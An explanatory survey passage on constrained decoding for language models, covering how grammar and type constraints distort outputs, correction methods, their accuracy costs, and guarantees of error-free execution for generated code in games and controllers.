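Low feasible mass, meaning low total probability on the tokens the grammar allows, often has nothing to do with doubt about the answer. A model that would naturally begin with "The answer is" may give very little probability to the opening brace that JSON requires. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. Under the constraint, it returned 27, the value of 2*x* − 1. When it could first write an unconstrained draft, it returned the correct answer, 14.

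### Why blocking favours the wrong command

A second problem arises because the check asks whether an allowed ending exists, and ignores how likely the model is to write it. Suppose somebody asks for 45 minutes of water on the tomatoes, although the limit is 30, and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. After `open_valve(2, ` it has two options:

- **A:** `4`, with probability 0.9, because it is about to write 45. The only allowed ending is then `)`, which would mean four minutes, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01.
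- **B:** `3`, with probability 0.1, because it might reduce the time to the maximum. The model then writes an allowed ending, almost always `0)`, with probability 0.9.

Both digits pass the check, so the software allows either, and the model picks `4` 90% of the time. When it does, the software then blocks the `5`, and the only way to finish is `open_valve(2, 4)`, which opens the valve for four minutes instead of the 45 the person asked for.

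If the model wrote freely, it would produce an allowed command through A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and through B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. B would therefore account for 0.09 / 0.099, or about 91%, of its allowed outputs, and A for 9%. Blocking one token at a time almost exactly reverses these shares, because it multiplies the probability of a complete output by 1/α at every step, where α is the feasible mass. The ending after `4` has a feasible mass of only 0.01, so that output's probability rises a hundredfold, while the probability of the command for half an hour rises by only about 11%.

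Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time when unconstrained. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only `00000` and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with a 0, the grammar forced it to finish with `00000`. This can happen even when the model has no strong preference. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work out the same grammar for a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. Each of the 17 allowed strings should appear one time in 17, but under blocking, `00000` appears half the time.

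To reproduce the model's own preferences among allowed outputs, the software would have to choose each token *t* with a probability proportional to

*P*(*t*) × *c*(*t*),

where *P*(*t*) is the model's probability for the token and *c*(*t*) is the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would finish with an allowed string. In the example, *c* is 0.01 for `4` and 0.9 for `3`. Ordinary blocking treats *c* as 1 whenever it is above zero. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same rule, from which it follows that blocking leaves the model's preferences intact only if every allowed token has the same chance of a valid ending. A closed list of commands labelled A to D comes close to this, because a single letter settles the whole command and leaves nothing to go wrong afterwards. Long numbers, names and nested code are riskier, because the model can commit itself several tokens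 before the conflict appears.

### Corrections and what they cost

The exact correction is impractical to compute for most grammars, because *c*(*t*) depends on every way the model might continue. The simplest alternative is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without constraints and outputs are discarded until one is allowed. Allowed outputs keep exactly the relative probabilities the model gave them. In the 45-minute example, this would take about ten attempts on average, since just under 10% of outputs from that point are allowed. It could take millions of attempts for a grammar that the model rarely follows by chance.

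Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, updates its weights after each attempt. It starts with ordinary blocking, and once it has written `open_valve(2, 4)`, it records that only 1% of the probability after `4` led to an allowed ending. On the next attempt, it gives `4` a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. It has not yet tried `3`, so it still uses *c* = 1 there and gives `3` a weight of 0.1. It therefore picks `3` about 92% of the time, and with more attempts this approaches the true 91%.

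That works quickly when there are two branches, but code has far more. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge. Özgü and colleagues timed it on fourteen small grammars for expressions over binary numbers, where it took an average of 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 seconds for ordinary blocking. On a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, a single output took about 84 minutes. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) accept some of the distortion to reduce computation.

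Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, does the slow part once per grammar. It lets the language model write 1,000 outputs freely, checks which are valid, and trains a small statistical model to estimate *c*(*t*) from the next token and the parser's current state. Training takes at most five minutes. SHIM's simpler version, which uses logistic regression, came closer than blocking to the language model's true preferences on 12 of the 14 small grammars and on three of four SQL queries. It was slightly faster than blocking on the small grammars, at 2.5 seconds per output, probably because it avoided dead ends that take a long time to complete. It was slower on the SQL queries, at 4.8 seconds against 3.9. The SQL evidence is limited, though, and all of it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself to write under the grammar,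 with rewards for its complete outputs.

These corrections only restore the model's preferences among outputs the grammar allows. The garden's grammar doesn't allow questions, so even with a perfect correction, the model could only open or close a valve, not ask about the beds by the wall.

Reddy and colleagues keep the decoder unchanged but give the model a draft to read. The model first writes this draft without any constraint, then writes the final output under the grammar with the draft in view, which adds a second round of writing. If the draft gives the limit as 30 minutes, the model is much more likely to begin with `3`, so blocking has less to change. On the GSM8K word problems, a model with 1 billion parameters gave a correct answer in the right format 15.2% of the time with ordinary blocking and 39.0% with a draft. Across six models and four sets of problems, the average rose from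 32.9% to 43.5%.

### The price in accuracy

These gains may come less from repairing distortion than Reddy and colleagues suggest. A format with only an answer field leaves a model no room to work through the problem, and a draft provides that room whether or not the format is enforced. *The Format Tax* tried to separate the two effects. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave six open-weight models the same problems under three conditions: no format requirement, a prompt requesting a format (JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX), and that prompt plus constrained decoding.

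Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present when the prompt only requested the format. Accuracy fell most where the format made a response much shorter or much longer than it would otherwise have been. Separating the reasoning from the formatting, by having the models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format, recovered most of the loss. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and fell in two.

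Better decoding can therefore recover only a small part of the average loss, but some individual failures are large. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and improved on some tasks. When software enforced XML, however, GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. Its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, did not have this problem with the same prompt, and Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model on JSON but not on other enforced formats. Because the output was always well-formed, only checking the answers could have revealed the problem.

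Other evidence suggests that output format often has little or no effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal inference analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that earlier comparisons were confounded by other differences between prompts. Together, the results give developers little reason to avoid a format they need, but good reason to test it with the model they plan to use and to let the model reason before the constraint begins.

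The 1.6-point figure doesn't carry over to the garden. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick studied formats that determine how a model presents an answer, and they warn against applying their results to code or tool calls, where the constraint also determines which answers are possible. A different Lee (2026) tested tool calls in *Repair, Not Improvement* and noticed that a grammar both blocks tokens and determines where the output stops. The usual comparison, of a model with and without the grammar, combines the two effects. For one small model working in Korean, stopping after the first line lowered its accuracy at declining unsuitable requests by 20.0 points, and blocking tokens raised it by 19.5, so the usual comparison would have shown a loss of half a point.

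## Code that also obeys type and safety rules

Suppose the garden's small language lets the model name a length of time once and then reuse it:

```
let soak = 20
water 2 for soak
water 4 for soaking
```

A grammar for this language accepts all three lines. It has to allow any name after `for`, because nobody can list in advance the names a program will declare. But no line declares `soaking`, so the controller has no number of minutes for zone 4. If the language also has text values, the grammar also accepts `let soak = "long"`, and the controller receives a word where it needs a number. Adding a stack doesn't solve this, because a stack can match brackets but can't keep a list of declared names to consult later.

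Type errors caused 94% of the failed compilations in Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript experiments, so their decoder enforces type rules as well as the grammar.

### Five ways to finish a call

The difference shows up in an unfinished function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
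```

The second line converts the text to a number and stores it as `num`. The function `parseInt` reads a whole number out of text, so its first input must be text, which programmers call a string. Mündler and colleagues compare five continuations:

| Continuation | What is wrong with it | Grammar only | Grammar and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Ends the statement with a bracket still open | Rejects | Rejects |
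| `ber` | Turns `num` into `number`, which no line declares | Accepts | Rejects |
| `()` | Calls `num` as if it were a function | Accepts | Rejects |
| `, 10)` | Gives `parseInt` a number instead of text | Accepts | Rejects |
| `.toString()` | Nothing: it converts the number to text | Accepts | Accepts |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B, an open-weight model from 2023, generated `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With types enforced, it generated `.toString()` instead. But type rules can also reject code that would run correctly. Compilers turn TypeScript into JavaScript, where `parseInt` automatically converts a number to text, so the rejected call would usually have worked.

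Like the tools that enforce a grammar, the decoder uses an automaton, but each state also holds the names declared so far, their types, and the type that the current position requires. After `parseInt(num`, the state records a number where text is required. The code can still become valid if the model converts the number to text. To check whether this is possible, the decoder searches a graph that links each type to the types its operations produce. From a number, `.toString` leads to a function that takes no arguments, and calling that function leads to text, so the decoder allows `.toString()`. It blocks `, 10)` because the comma would end the argument while it is still a number.

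Some operations produce ever more complicated types, so the search could run forever. The decoder avoids this by skipping types that are much more complex than the ones it starts from or needs. As a result, it can block an unusual program that obeys the type rules. For a simplified language, Mündler and colleagues prove that it never accepts a finished program that breaks those rules.

### Well-typed programs that are still wrong

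Six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote TypeScript solutions to 543 short problems from HumanEval and MBPP. They also translated Python solutions into TypeScript and repaired programs that had failed to compile. When the models wrote from scratch, enforcing types removed 74.8% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP, while a perfect grammar check would have removed 9.0% and 4.8%.

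The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% on average for new programs and about 5% for translations. These are relative increases, so they amount to only a few percentage points.

The results for one model, Gemma 2 27B, show why the gain was so small. It attempted each of the 159 HumanEval problems four times, producing 636 programs. About 194 of these failed their tests, but only 15 of those failures were programs that didn't compile. Enforcing types reduced the number that didn't compile from 15 to 2 and raised the pass rate from 69.5% to 71.2%. It could not fix the other 180 or so, which compiled but behaved incorrectly.

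Type rules help more where compilation errors are common. In the repair task, where every program had already failed to compile, they increased the number of correct programs by 37%. Mündler and colleagues also point to languages with less training data, such as OCaml and Haskell, where leading models of early 2025 produced code that failed to compile 40% to 60% of the time.

A type rule can also require a value without determining which value is right. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor smaller than itself, but the function returned nothing when its loop found no divisor. TypeScript requires the function to return a number in every case, so the decoder forced the model to add another statement, and it wrote `return 1`. That was sensible, but `return 7` would also have satisfied the rule.

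Many of the remaining compilation errors came from programs that the models never finished. In one case, CodeLlama 34B began to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such operation. The decoder blocked this, so the model wrote `.toString` instead, then added one conversion and reversal after another until it ran out of space. Blocking had led the model into code it was unlikely to finish, as can also happen with a grammar. Enforcing types also slowed generation by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

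### Rules that developers can write themselves

The TypeScript decoder took more than 11,000 lines of Python and enforces one kind of rule for one language. Nagy and colleagues built ChopChop to let developers add their own rules. A developer supplies a grammar and a set of *pruners*, functions that discard programs breaking a rule. Pruners work on syntax trees, the structures a parser builds from code. In a syntax tree, `1+2` is a sum with two branches, one for each number.

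Suppose a model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and it has written `1+2` so far. Infinitely many programs begin this way. ChopChop represents them all with a finite structure that refers back to itself, much as a grammar rule can. One pruner discards every program that contains an even number, and another discards every program with an odd total.

If the next token is `+`, the number 2 is complete. Every remaining tree then contains an even number, so the pruners discard them all and ChopChop blocks the token. If the next token is another `2`, the model could still write `1+221`, which adds two odd numbers to make 222. At least one tree survives, so ChopChop allows the token.

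One test used a small language that Nagy and colleagues made up. Three open-weight models had to rewrite formulas without changing what the formulas calculate, and ChopChop's pruner kept only programs that it could show to be equivalent to the original. In 300 attempts per condition, across different models, prompts and amounts of randomness, the models succeeded 26 times without constraints, 39 times with a grammar and 242 times with the pruner.

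The comparison somewhat overstates the pruner's advantage, because the models were small and didn't know the language, and many unconstrained attempts failed only because they included explanations. It also showed that the grammar can accept an English sentence as a valid program, because a name followed by other names is a function call in this language. Under the grammar, CodeLlama-7B wrote a line beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version", and the parser read it as a function called `Here` with a series of inputs. The pruner rejects such a line because a program full of undeclared names can't be equivalent to the original.

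Nagy and colleagues also wrote a pruner for TypeScript's type rules and tested it on 72 problems. Across all models and settings, 72% of programs compiled without constraints, 60% with a grammar and 86% with the pruner. The grammar lowered the rate because it covered only part of TypeScript and blocked valid code outside that part. The specialized decoder from Mündler and colleagues, which covers more of the language, reached 96%. A general tool therefore saves a developer from building a decoder, but someone still has to describe the language in enough detail.

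### Handing safety conditions to a solver

Type rules don't cover every error that a developer can predict from the code. Maghera and colleagues give this unfinished function in C, a language that leaves most safety checks to the programmer:

```c
void foo(int num) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / num;
```

The second line requests memory for one whole number and stores its address in `x`. The third divides 16 by `num` and writes the result to that address. Every name is declared and every type is right, but the code can still fail in two ways. If `malloc` cannot allocate the memory, it returns a null pointer, and the third line writes to an invalid address. If `num` is 0, the third line divides by zero. Both are undefined behaviour in C, which means that the language standard does not define what happens next. The model cannot fix either error by adding code after the third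 line.

Whether the line is safe depends on the values the variables can have when the program reaches it. Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop's trees are poorly suited to such rules, because they would need separate branches for every possible value. Their tool, AGDecode, attaches information to each part of the syntax tree, such as which variables exist and what is known about their values. It turns the rules into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all hold at once. Parts of the program that the model hasn't written yet appear in the formulas as unknowns. Z3 has to establish that there is at least one way to finish the program that is safe for every input.

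The rule for division is short. If the left side has the value *v*₁ and the right side *v*₂, then the result is

*v* = *v*₁ ÷ *v*₂, with *v*₂ ≠ 0.

In the example, *v*₂ is `num`, which can be any whole number because it comes from outside the function. The solver finds that `num` = 0 breaks the rule, so AGDecode has to block the division. Now suppose the model had first written a check:

```c
    if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;
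    *x = 16 / num;
```

The function now stops early if `x` is null or `num` is 0. The program reaches the division only when neither is true, so *v*₂ = 0 would contradict the conditions already in the solver, and AGDecode can allow the line.

The same approach could in principle limit how much water the lettuces get. The developer would attach a running total of minutes for zone 3 to each point in the program and require that total to stay at or below 30. The loop that calls `open_valve(3, 30)` forty-eight times would break this rule on its second pass.

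Maghera and colleagues tested AGDecode with CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks they adapted from C++ to C. AGDecode prohibited null pointers, division by zero and the use of a variable before it has a value. In one program, the model first wrote `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the list `arr` is null, and AGDecode later allowed the model to write code that reads from the list. When the researchers deleted that line, AGDecode blocked the same read.

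The solver had five seconds for each check, and between 21.7% and 25.4% of checks ran out of time, depending on how much randomness the model used. The solver typically needed only a millisecond or two to find an error, but usually took one to two seconds to confirm that a token was safe. Half-written expressions caused most of the timeouts. After `arr[i`, the index could still become `i + 1`, `i * 2` or a longer name that starts with `i`, and the solver has to consider them all. Once the model closes the bracket, the check becomes easy. Checking at the end of each statement would therefore be more practical than checking every token.

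When a check times out, the developer can choose between two policies. A conservative decoder rejects the token, which keeps out unsafe code but may also block good code and leave the model with no allowed way to continue. A speculative decoder accepts the token provisionally and checks the text again a few tokens later. The model can keep writing, but the guarantee lapses until a later check succeeds. If that check fails, any token added since the last successful check may be at fault, and the decoder has to go back to find and replace the one that caused the failure.

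The test used the speculative policy, but the prototype can't backtrack, which Maghera and colleagues call a severe limitation. They report no overall success rate for the 77 programs. Their results show that a solver can often judge unfinished C code quickly enough to be useful, but not that the method produces more working programs.

### Does meaning matter more than grammar?

These tools are all based on the idea that rules about what code means prevent more failures than rules about its form. Two further experiments compare the two kinds of rule directly, and which kind works better depends on the model and on how success is measured.

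Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026), in *Projectional Decoding*, keep a graph of the program alongside its text. The graph marks which parts are certain, which are still possible and which the rules exclude. They tested this method on short programs that answer questions about a scene of simple objects. A grammar can enforce the form of these programs, but not rules such as "a filter must receive a set of objects". The table shows how many programs from three sizes of the Qwen3 model obeyed all such rules, and how many gave the correct answer.

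| Model size | No constraints | Grammar | Grammar and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4.3% valid, 2.3% correct | 48.7% valid, 28.0% correct | 73.7% valid, 36.0% correct |
| 8 billion | 60.3% valid, 38.7% correct | 61.0% valid, 37.3% correct | 79.7% valid, 40.0% correct |
| 14 billion | 55.4% valid, 37.7% correct | 58.3% valid, 36.7% correct | 73.3% valid, 37.3% correct |

The grammar accounts for most of the improvement in the smallest model, which rarely produced a well-formed program by itself. The two larger models usually wrote well-formed programs already, so the grammar added little, while the rules of meaning raised validity by 15 to 19 percentage points over the grammar alone. Yet correct answers barely increased, and the largest model did slightly better without constraints. Chen and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. Their decoder can't go back either, which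 may be why even the fully constrained models often ended with an invalid program.

*TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) reports larger gains. It treats generation as a search through partial programs and drops any branch that breaks a rule. CodeLlama-7B solved 32.3% of a set of short Python problems without constraints, 34.0% with Python's grammar enforced, and 47.5% with types enforced as well. It solved 60.0% in a separate run that enforced neither grammar nor types and only discarded finished programs that failed sample tests.

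Several things inflate these differences. The sample tests also counted towards the final score, so the run constrained by them was scored partly on tests it had already used. The run with type rules needed more than twice as many model steps as the unconstrained run and took twelve times as long. The unconstrained model's score varied from 32.3% to 49.6% between experiments, partly because they used different sets of problems, so the grammar's gain of 1.7 points may mean very little.

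When only the prompt described the rules, the model broke the grammar in 2.4% of programs, broke the combined type and grammar rules in 25.9%, and failed the sample tests in 55.6%. Enforcing a rule can only prevent errors the model would otherwise make, and even this small model from 2023 seldom made grammar errors in Python.

Checking finished programs can provide most of the benefit of enforcing rules during generation. Princis and colleagues also let the model write whole programs, checked each one, and retried up to five times. This solved 57.6% of the problems, compared with 60.7% when the same rules guided the search. Sample tests only work on complete programs, so most of the improvement came from a good check and the chance to try again. For Rust, a language with strict rules about how programs use memory, their search used an existing code analyser as the model wrote. The share of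 programs that compiled rose from 63.8% to 88.3%, but each took more than four times as long to generate.

### Who writes the rules

All of these guarantees cover only what the rules cover, and people have to write those rules correctly. Maghera and colleagues concede that writing them by hand is complex and "highly susceptible to human error". They left out a full model of the computer's memory to save solving time, so AGDecode can't rule out memory errors in general. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that pruners are awkward to write, and ChopChop doesn't prevent a developer from writing one that runs forever. Mistakes also occur in checkers that specialists have maintained for years. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound (2026)* is a study of soundness bugs, which let the Rust compiler accept programs it should reject.

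Mündler and colleagues argue that the work is worth it because many programming languages share the same features, so much of their TypeScript decoder should carry over to others. They add that designers of future languages could build compilers to check unfinished programs from the outset. Nagy and colleagues likewise expect developers to write pruners once for a whole domain rather than for each task. AGDecode keeps the rules separate from the software that checks them, so a developer can state a condition like the one for division in a single line and leave the reasoning to the solver.

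These replies mostly concern the effort of writing rules. Developers can also check their rules for mistakes if the programming language is an established one. Mündler and colleagues wrote about four hundred tests for their decoder and frequently compared its behaviour with that of the official TypeScript compiler. There is no official compiler to check a garden's watering rules against. If the developer limits zone 3 to a total of 30 minutes but counts only the minutes within one program, the solver will correctly find that each program obeys the rule. Two 30-minute programs, sent an hour apart, would still give the lettuces an hour of water.

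## Code that is guaranteed to run without errors

A program can obey every type rule and still crash or run forever. Suppose the garden gains a moisture sensor, and somebody asks for water on the tomatoes until the soil is damp. The model writes:

```python
while soil_is_dry(2):
    open_valve(2, 1)
```

Every name is declared and every value has the right type, but the loop never ends if the sensor breaks and always reports dry soil. AGDecode would not block a loop like this in C either, because Maghera and colleagues gave it no rule about whether a program ends.

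### Why no checker can judge every program

Ideally, a developer would have a checker that reads any program and reports whether it will finish without an error. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such checker can exist for a general-purpose language. The proof assumes that somebody has built one, here called `finishes`, and then uses it in a new function:

```python
def contrary():
    if finishes(contrary):
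        while True:
            pass
```

The last two lines are an endless loop that does nothing. The checker is wrong about `contrary` whichever answer it gives. If it reports that `contrary` finishes, `contrary` enters the loop and never finishes. If it reports that `contrary` doesn't finish, `contrary` skips the loop and ends at once.

This rules out only a checker that gives a correct answer for every program. A checker can still be reliable if it may answer "don't know" or reject some programs that would have run without errors. A developer can also restrict the language until the question becomes easy to answer. Nobody can write `contrary` in the small garden language, where each line has the form `water ZONE for MINUTES`. The language has no loops, so a program of ten lines always finishes within 300 minutes.

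The garden language can't do much, though. Li, Rahili and Zhao of Netflix set out to guarantee that every program runs to completion while still allowing loops, functions and conditions.

### A game that writes its own rules

They tested their method in Dungeon Crawl Infinite, a turn-based game in which the player explores a dungeon and fights monsters. The player can type a phrase such as "mobility or teleport", and a language model writes three new abilities to choose from. These abilities, called talents, are scripts that the game engine runs directly. Talents can apply effects such as poison, which are also scripts. The engine runs an effect's functions at set moments, such as at the end of a turn or when a character takes damage.

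The model writes in sLua, a restricted version of Lua, a small language that many games use for scripts. Scripts can act on the game only through 55 functions that Li and colleagues provide, such as one that changes a character's health. Each script must also fit a template. The one for talents looks roughly like this:

```lua
do
    ...
    NewTalent({
        name = ...,
        Do = ...,
        GetRange = ...,
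        GetCooldown = ...,
        GetDescription = ...
    });
end
```

`Do` runs when a character uses the talent, and `GetDescription` returns the talent's description for the player. These slots take whole functions, unlike the garden's slots, which take a number from a short list, and the model can also write helper functions above them. No developer could review every possible script, so the guarantee that a script runs without errors has to come from the language.

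### A tree of parsers

Li and colleagues split the grammar of sLua into more than a dozen small grammars, each for one construct, such as a number expression, a function call or an `if` block. These grammars have their own gaps, which the software fills during generation with the names and types that the program can use at that point.

In one example from the study, the model had defined three helper functions and then started a new line:

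```lua
local range: number = 6 +
```

The line declares a number, so the software creates a parser for number expressions and looks up every name that could lead to a number. It found the three helper functions and two of the game's global tables. The model may write one of those names, a digit, a sign or an opening bracket. Without constraints, it wrote `user.GetTalentLevel()`. The name `user` appeared many times in the lines above, but only as an input inside the helper functions, so it had no value here and the script would have crashed.

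When several constructs could come next, the software creates a parser for each as a branch of a tree. It passes each new piece of code to every branch and deletes the branches that can't accept it. Once a branch has read its whole construct, the parser above it resumes. The tree stays small because sLua puts a variable's type before its value, so the software rarely has to consider values of several types at once.

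At each step, the tree produces a regular expression that describes the next piece of code. The expression includes whatever symbol may follow, such as a closing bracket or a semicolon, so that the software can tell a finished 3 from the start of 30. The model finishes the number by writing that symbol. Like the TypeScript decoder, the parsers also force the model to add a missing return statement, by blocking the function's closing `end` until it does.

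### The restrictions behind the theorem

So far this resembles type-constrained decoding. To also prevent crashes and programs that never finish, Li and colleagues removed several features from the language and designed the game's functions to make up for the missing features.

The first to go was the null value. A Lua function that looks for a character on an empty square would normally return `nil`, and a script that then tries to change the health of `nil` crashes. In sLua, the script instead hands the engine a function to run:

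```lua
level.WithActorAt(coord, function(actor)
    actor.UpdateHealth(-5);
end);
```

The engine checks the square and runs the inner function only if somebody is standing there. Lists that can grow are missing for a similar reason, since a script might try to read an item beyond the end. To damage everyone near an explosion, a script passes the engine a function to apply to each square in range.

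Every loop runs a limited number of times, because the software stops `while` loops after 100 iterations and `for` loops count between two numbers that Lua calculates before the loop starts.

A function in sLua may call only functions defined above it. This prevents a function from calling itself, either directly or through other functions, which could make a program run forever even without a loop. Functions that the model defines also can't take other functions as inputs, because that might offer a way around the rule.

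Scripts that are short and harmless alone can still run forever if the engine lets them trigger each other. For example, if two characters each have a shield that reflects damage, a blow to one is reflected to the other, then back again, without end. The engine prevents this by not triggering any more effects once three are already running inside one another.

Given these restrictions, Li and colleagues prove that every talent or effect script their decoder successfully generates will terminate and run without errors in the game engine. The proof is by induction on the length of the program. They assume that all shorter blocks of code end. An `if` block then ends because the blocks inside it do, and a `while` loop ends because it repeats such a block at most 100 times. A call to a function the model wrote ends because it leads only to earlier code, and a call to a game function ends if the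 function passed to it ends. No step can crash, because every name exists, every type fits and no value is null.

The theorem assumes that the surrounding software is correct. The parsers have to implement the rules properly, and the translation from sLua to ordinary Lua has to preserve what the program does. Each of the 55 game functions also has to work in every state of the game for every input of the right type, including a negative radius or a damage value in the trillions. Li and colleagues designed the functions to meet this condition, but the proof assumes that they succeeded. Closed templates also depend on the part written by the developer being correct.

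A program that is guaranteed to terminate may still take far too long. Five nested `while` loops of 100 iterations each run the innermost code ten billion times. The `for` loops may also leave a gap in the proof of termination. The grammar for numbers allows division, and Lua evaluates `1/0` as infinity instead of reporting an error, so a loop that counts from 1 to `1/0` never ends in some versions of Lua. None of the published restrictions seems to exclude such a loop. A limit on running time would solve both problems.

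### Eight themes, ten runs each

In the experiment, each run had to produce a themed set of four talents and up to four effects, which could refer to one another. Each method had 80 runs, ten for each of eight themes, which included stealth, elemental magic and forbidden knowledge.

The constrained method used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024. The baselines were the same model without constraints and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024 and then one of the best commercial models for code. Each of the three setups ran with and without a repair round, in which the model received the location of the error in its script and what the parser had expected there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored every result from 1 to 100 for code quality and how well it matched the talents' descriptions, with failed runs counted as zero.

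The constrained model had the highest success rate and the best scores overall, especially with the repair round. Claude with repair scored between 90 and 100 in 38 of its 80 runs, compared with 33 runs for the constrained model with repair. That difference could easily be chance, and Claude was grading its own work. The constraint clearly helped a weaker model avoid failed runs, but there is no sign that it produced better abilities than a stronger model could write without it.

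The success rates count a baseline script as a failure if the sLua parser rejected it, whether or not it would have crashed the game. Some rejected scripts would surely have crashed, such as one that called a function the game doesn't have. Others were rejected only because they contained a comment or left out a variable's type, both of which ordinary Lua permits. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often unconstrained scripts would have interrupted play.

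Speed depended on how the software checked tokens. Qwen generated 18.89 tokens per second on eight graphics processors without constraints, and 7.64 with the new method. Two earlier techniques, which convert each pattern into an automaton that reads whole tokens, reached 2.04 and 1.47, because the permitted names change constantly and the software had to rebuild the automaton for nearly every piece of code. Li and colleagues instead check only the token that the model draws, as the TypeScript decoder does, and the first draw is usually valid. These speeds come from a single set of abilities, and one of the older techniques ran without an optimization that its inventors recommend.

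### Generation that never ends

The constrained method failed only when the model was still writing after 1,500 tokens, at which point Li and colleagues cut it off. These failures don't violate the theorem, which covers only scripts that the decoder completes, but the player still gets nothing after waiting.

The decoder ensures that a valid ending exists but doesn't force the model to write it. In one run, the model finished a calculation, left out the semicolon and began a new line with `/`. It was probably starting a comment with `//`, as many languages allow. sLua has no comments, so the parser read the single slash as a division sign, and the calculation had to continue. The model then started to write Lua's comment marker, `--`. The parser accepted the first dash as a minus sign and blocked the second. After that, the model added and subtracted the same terms endlessly.

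Li and colleagues suggest fixing this case by forbidding line breaks inside a calculation. Other runs failed for less specific reasons. In one, the model defined helper functions that only called earlier helpers, and it kept repeating the pattern. In another, the parser blocked what the model would otherwise have written after `return`, so the model wrote `return true and`, which required a further condition. It kept nesting this structure until the cut-off.

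The underlying cause is the distortion from blocking, which also affects much simpler formats. Users of several tools have reported JSON output that continues with endless blank space, because JSON allows any number of spaces between its parts. The developers of Outlines, a library for constrained decoding, responded by allowing only one space, but a model can still repeat something else.

Generation has to end if the language contains only finitely many strings. The garden's 120 commands are all short, so the model reaches a closing bracket within a few tokens. A developer could make sLua finite by limiting the length of scripts, but the decoder would then have to start guiding the script towards an ending before it reached the limit, because merely cutting the text off would leave the script incomplete.

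### Programs that run and do the wrong thing

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a talent does what its description says, as one of the scripts that never ended shows. According to its description, the talent would heal the character "every turn" for several turns. The code healed the character once and then applied an effect whose only setting was a bonus to accuracy. If the model had stopped in time, the talent would have run without an error, but its description would have misled the player. The template requires a description, and the parsers ensure that it is text, but no rule connects that text to what `Do` does. For this reason, Li and colleagues needed a second model to judge whether the description matched the code.

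The garden example has the same problem. If a model answers the request to water the tomatoes in zone 2 with `water 1 for 10`, the program waters the wrong zone, but a proof like the one for sLua would still guarantee that it runs without errors, because zones 1 and 2 are the same type of value.

Some of the restrictions also turn visible failures into silent ones. If the soil sensor is broken, the loop that waits for damp soil stops after its limit of 100 rounds, but by then the water has run for 100 minutes. If the script looks for a character on the wrong square, `WithActorAt` does nothing, whereas ordinary Lua would stop with an error message. Failing silently is better in a game, but in a garden the error message might be the only sign that something is wrong.

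The approach whose code runs most often can be the one that produces almost no game, as Liu and Tatar (2026) found in *Mage*. Four open-weight models wrote small games in C# for the Unity engine, without any restriction on the code. When the models were given only a description of the game, their code ran in 43% of attempts on average, compared with 14% when they were given a detailed specification extracted from a finished version. But the code written from the description created nearly empty scenes, and it scored 0.12 for reproducing the rules of the game, the lowest score the method allows. With the specification, scores for the steps needed to win were between 0.82 and 1. Those scores partly reflect copying, because the specification included the code of the original functions, and a different but playable design would have scored badly.

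### Games, robots and industrial controllers

Later work on games has mostly made the language smaller instead of proving more about a large one. *Real-Time World Crafting* (Drake and Dong, 2025) describes a prototype in which players invent spells and the model describes each spell as a list of ready-made components, such as a projectile or an element. The components contain all the code. Software checks that each component exists and that its values are in range. It fills in missing values with defaults, which keep the game running but which neither the player nor the model chose, and it replaces a script it can't repair with a harmless "fizzle". Partly because of these repairs, between 96% and 100% of spells were valid, depending on the model and prompt.

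So many spells were valid that Drake and Dong had to measure success differently, using a model to rate how well each spell matched the player's idea. Spells from larger models received higher ratings. Restricted languages can also help people spot a mismatch. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that the engine can display the targets and settings of a rule written in such a language.

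In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026), Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues train a model to write robot code, partly by rewarding programs that run in a simulator. Such training makes failures rarer but does not rule them out. For industrial controllers, *LLM4SFC* (2025) enforces a grammar on the charts that describe a machine's sequence of steps, which guarantees that the charts are syntactically valid.

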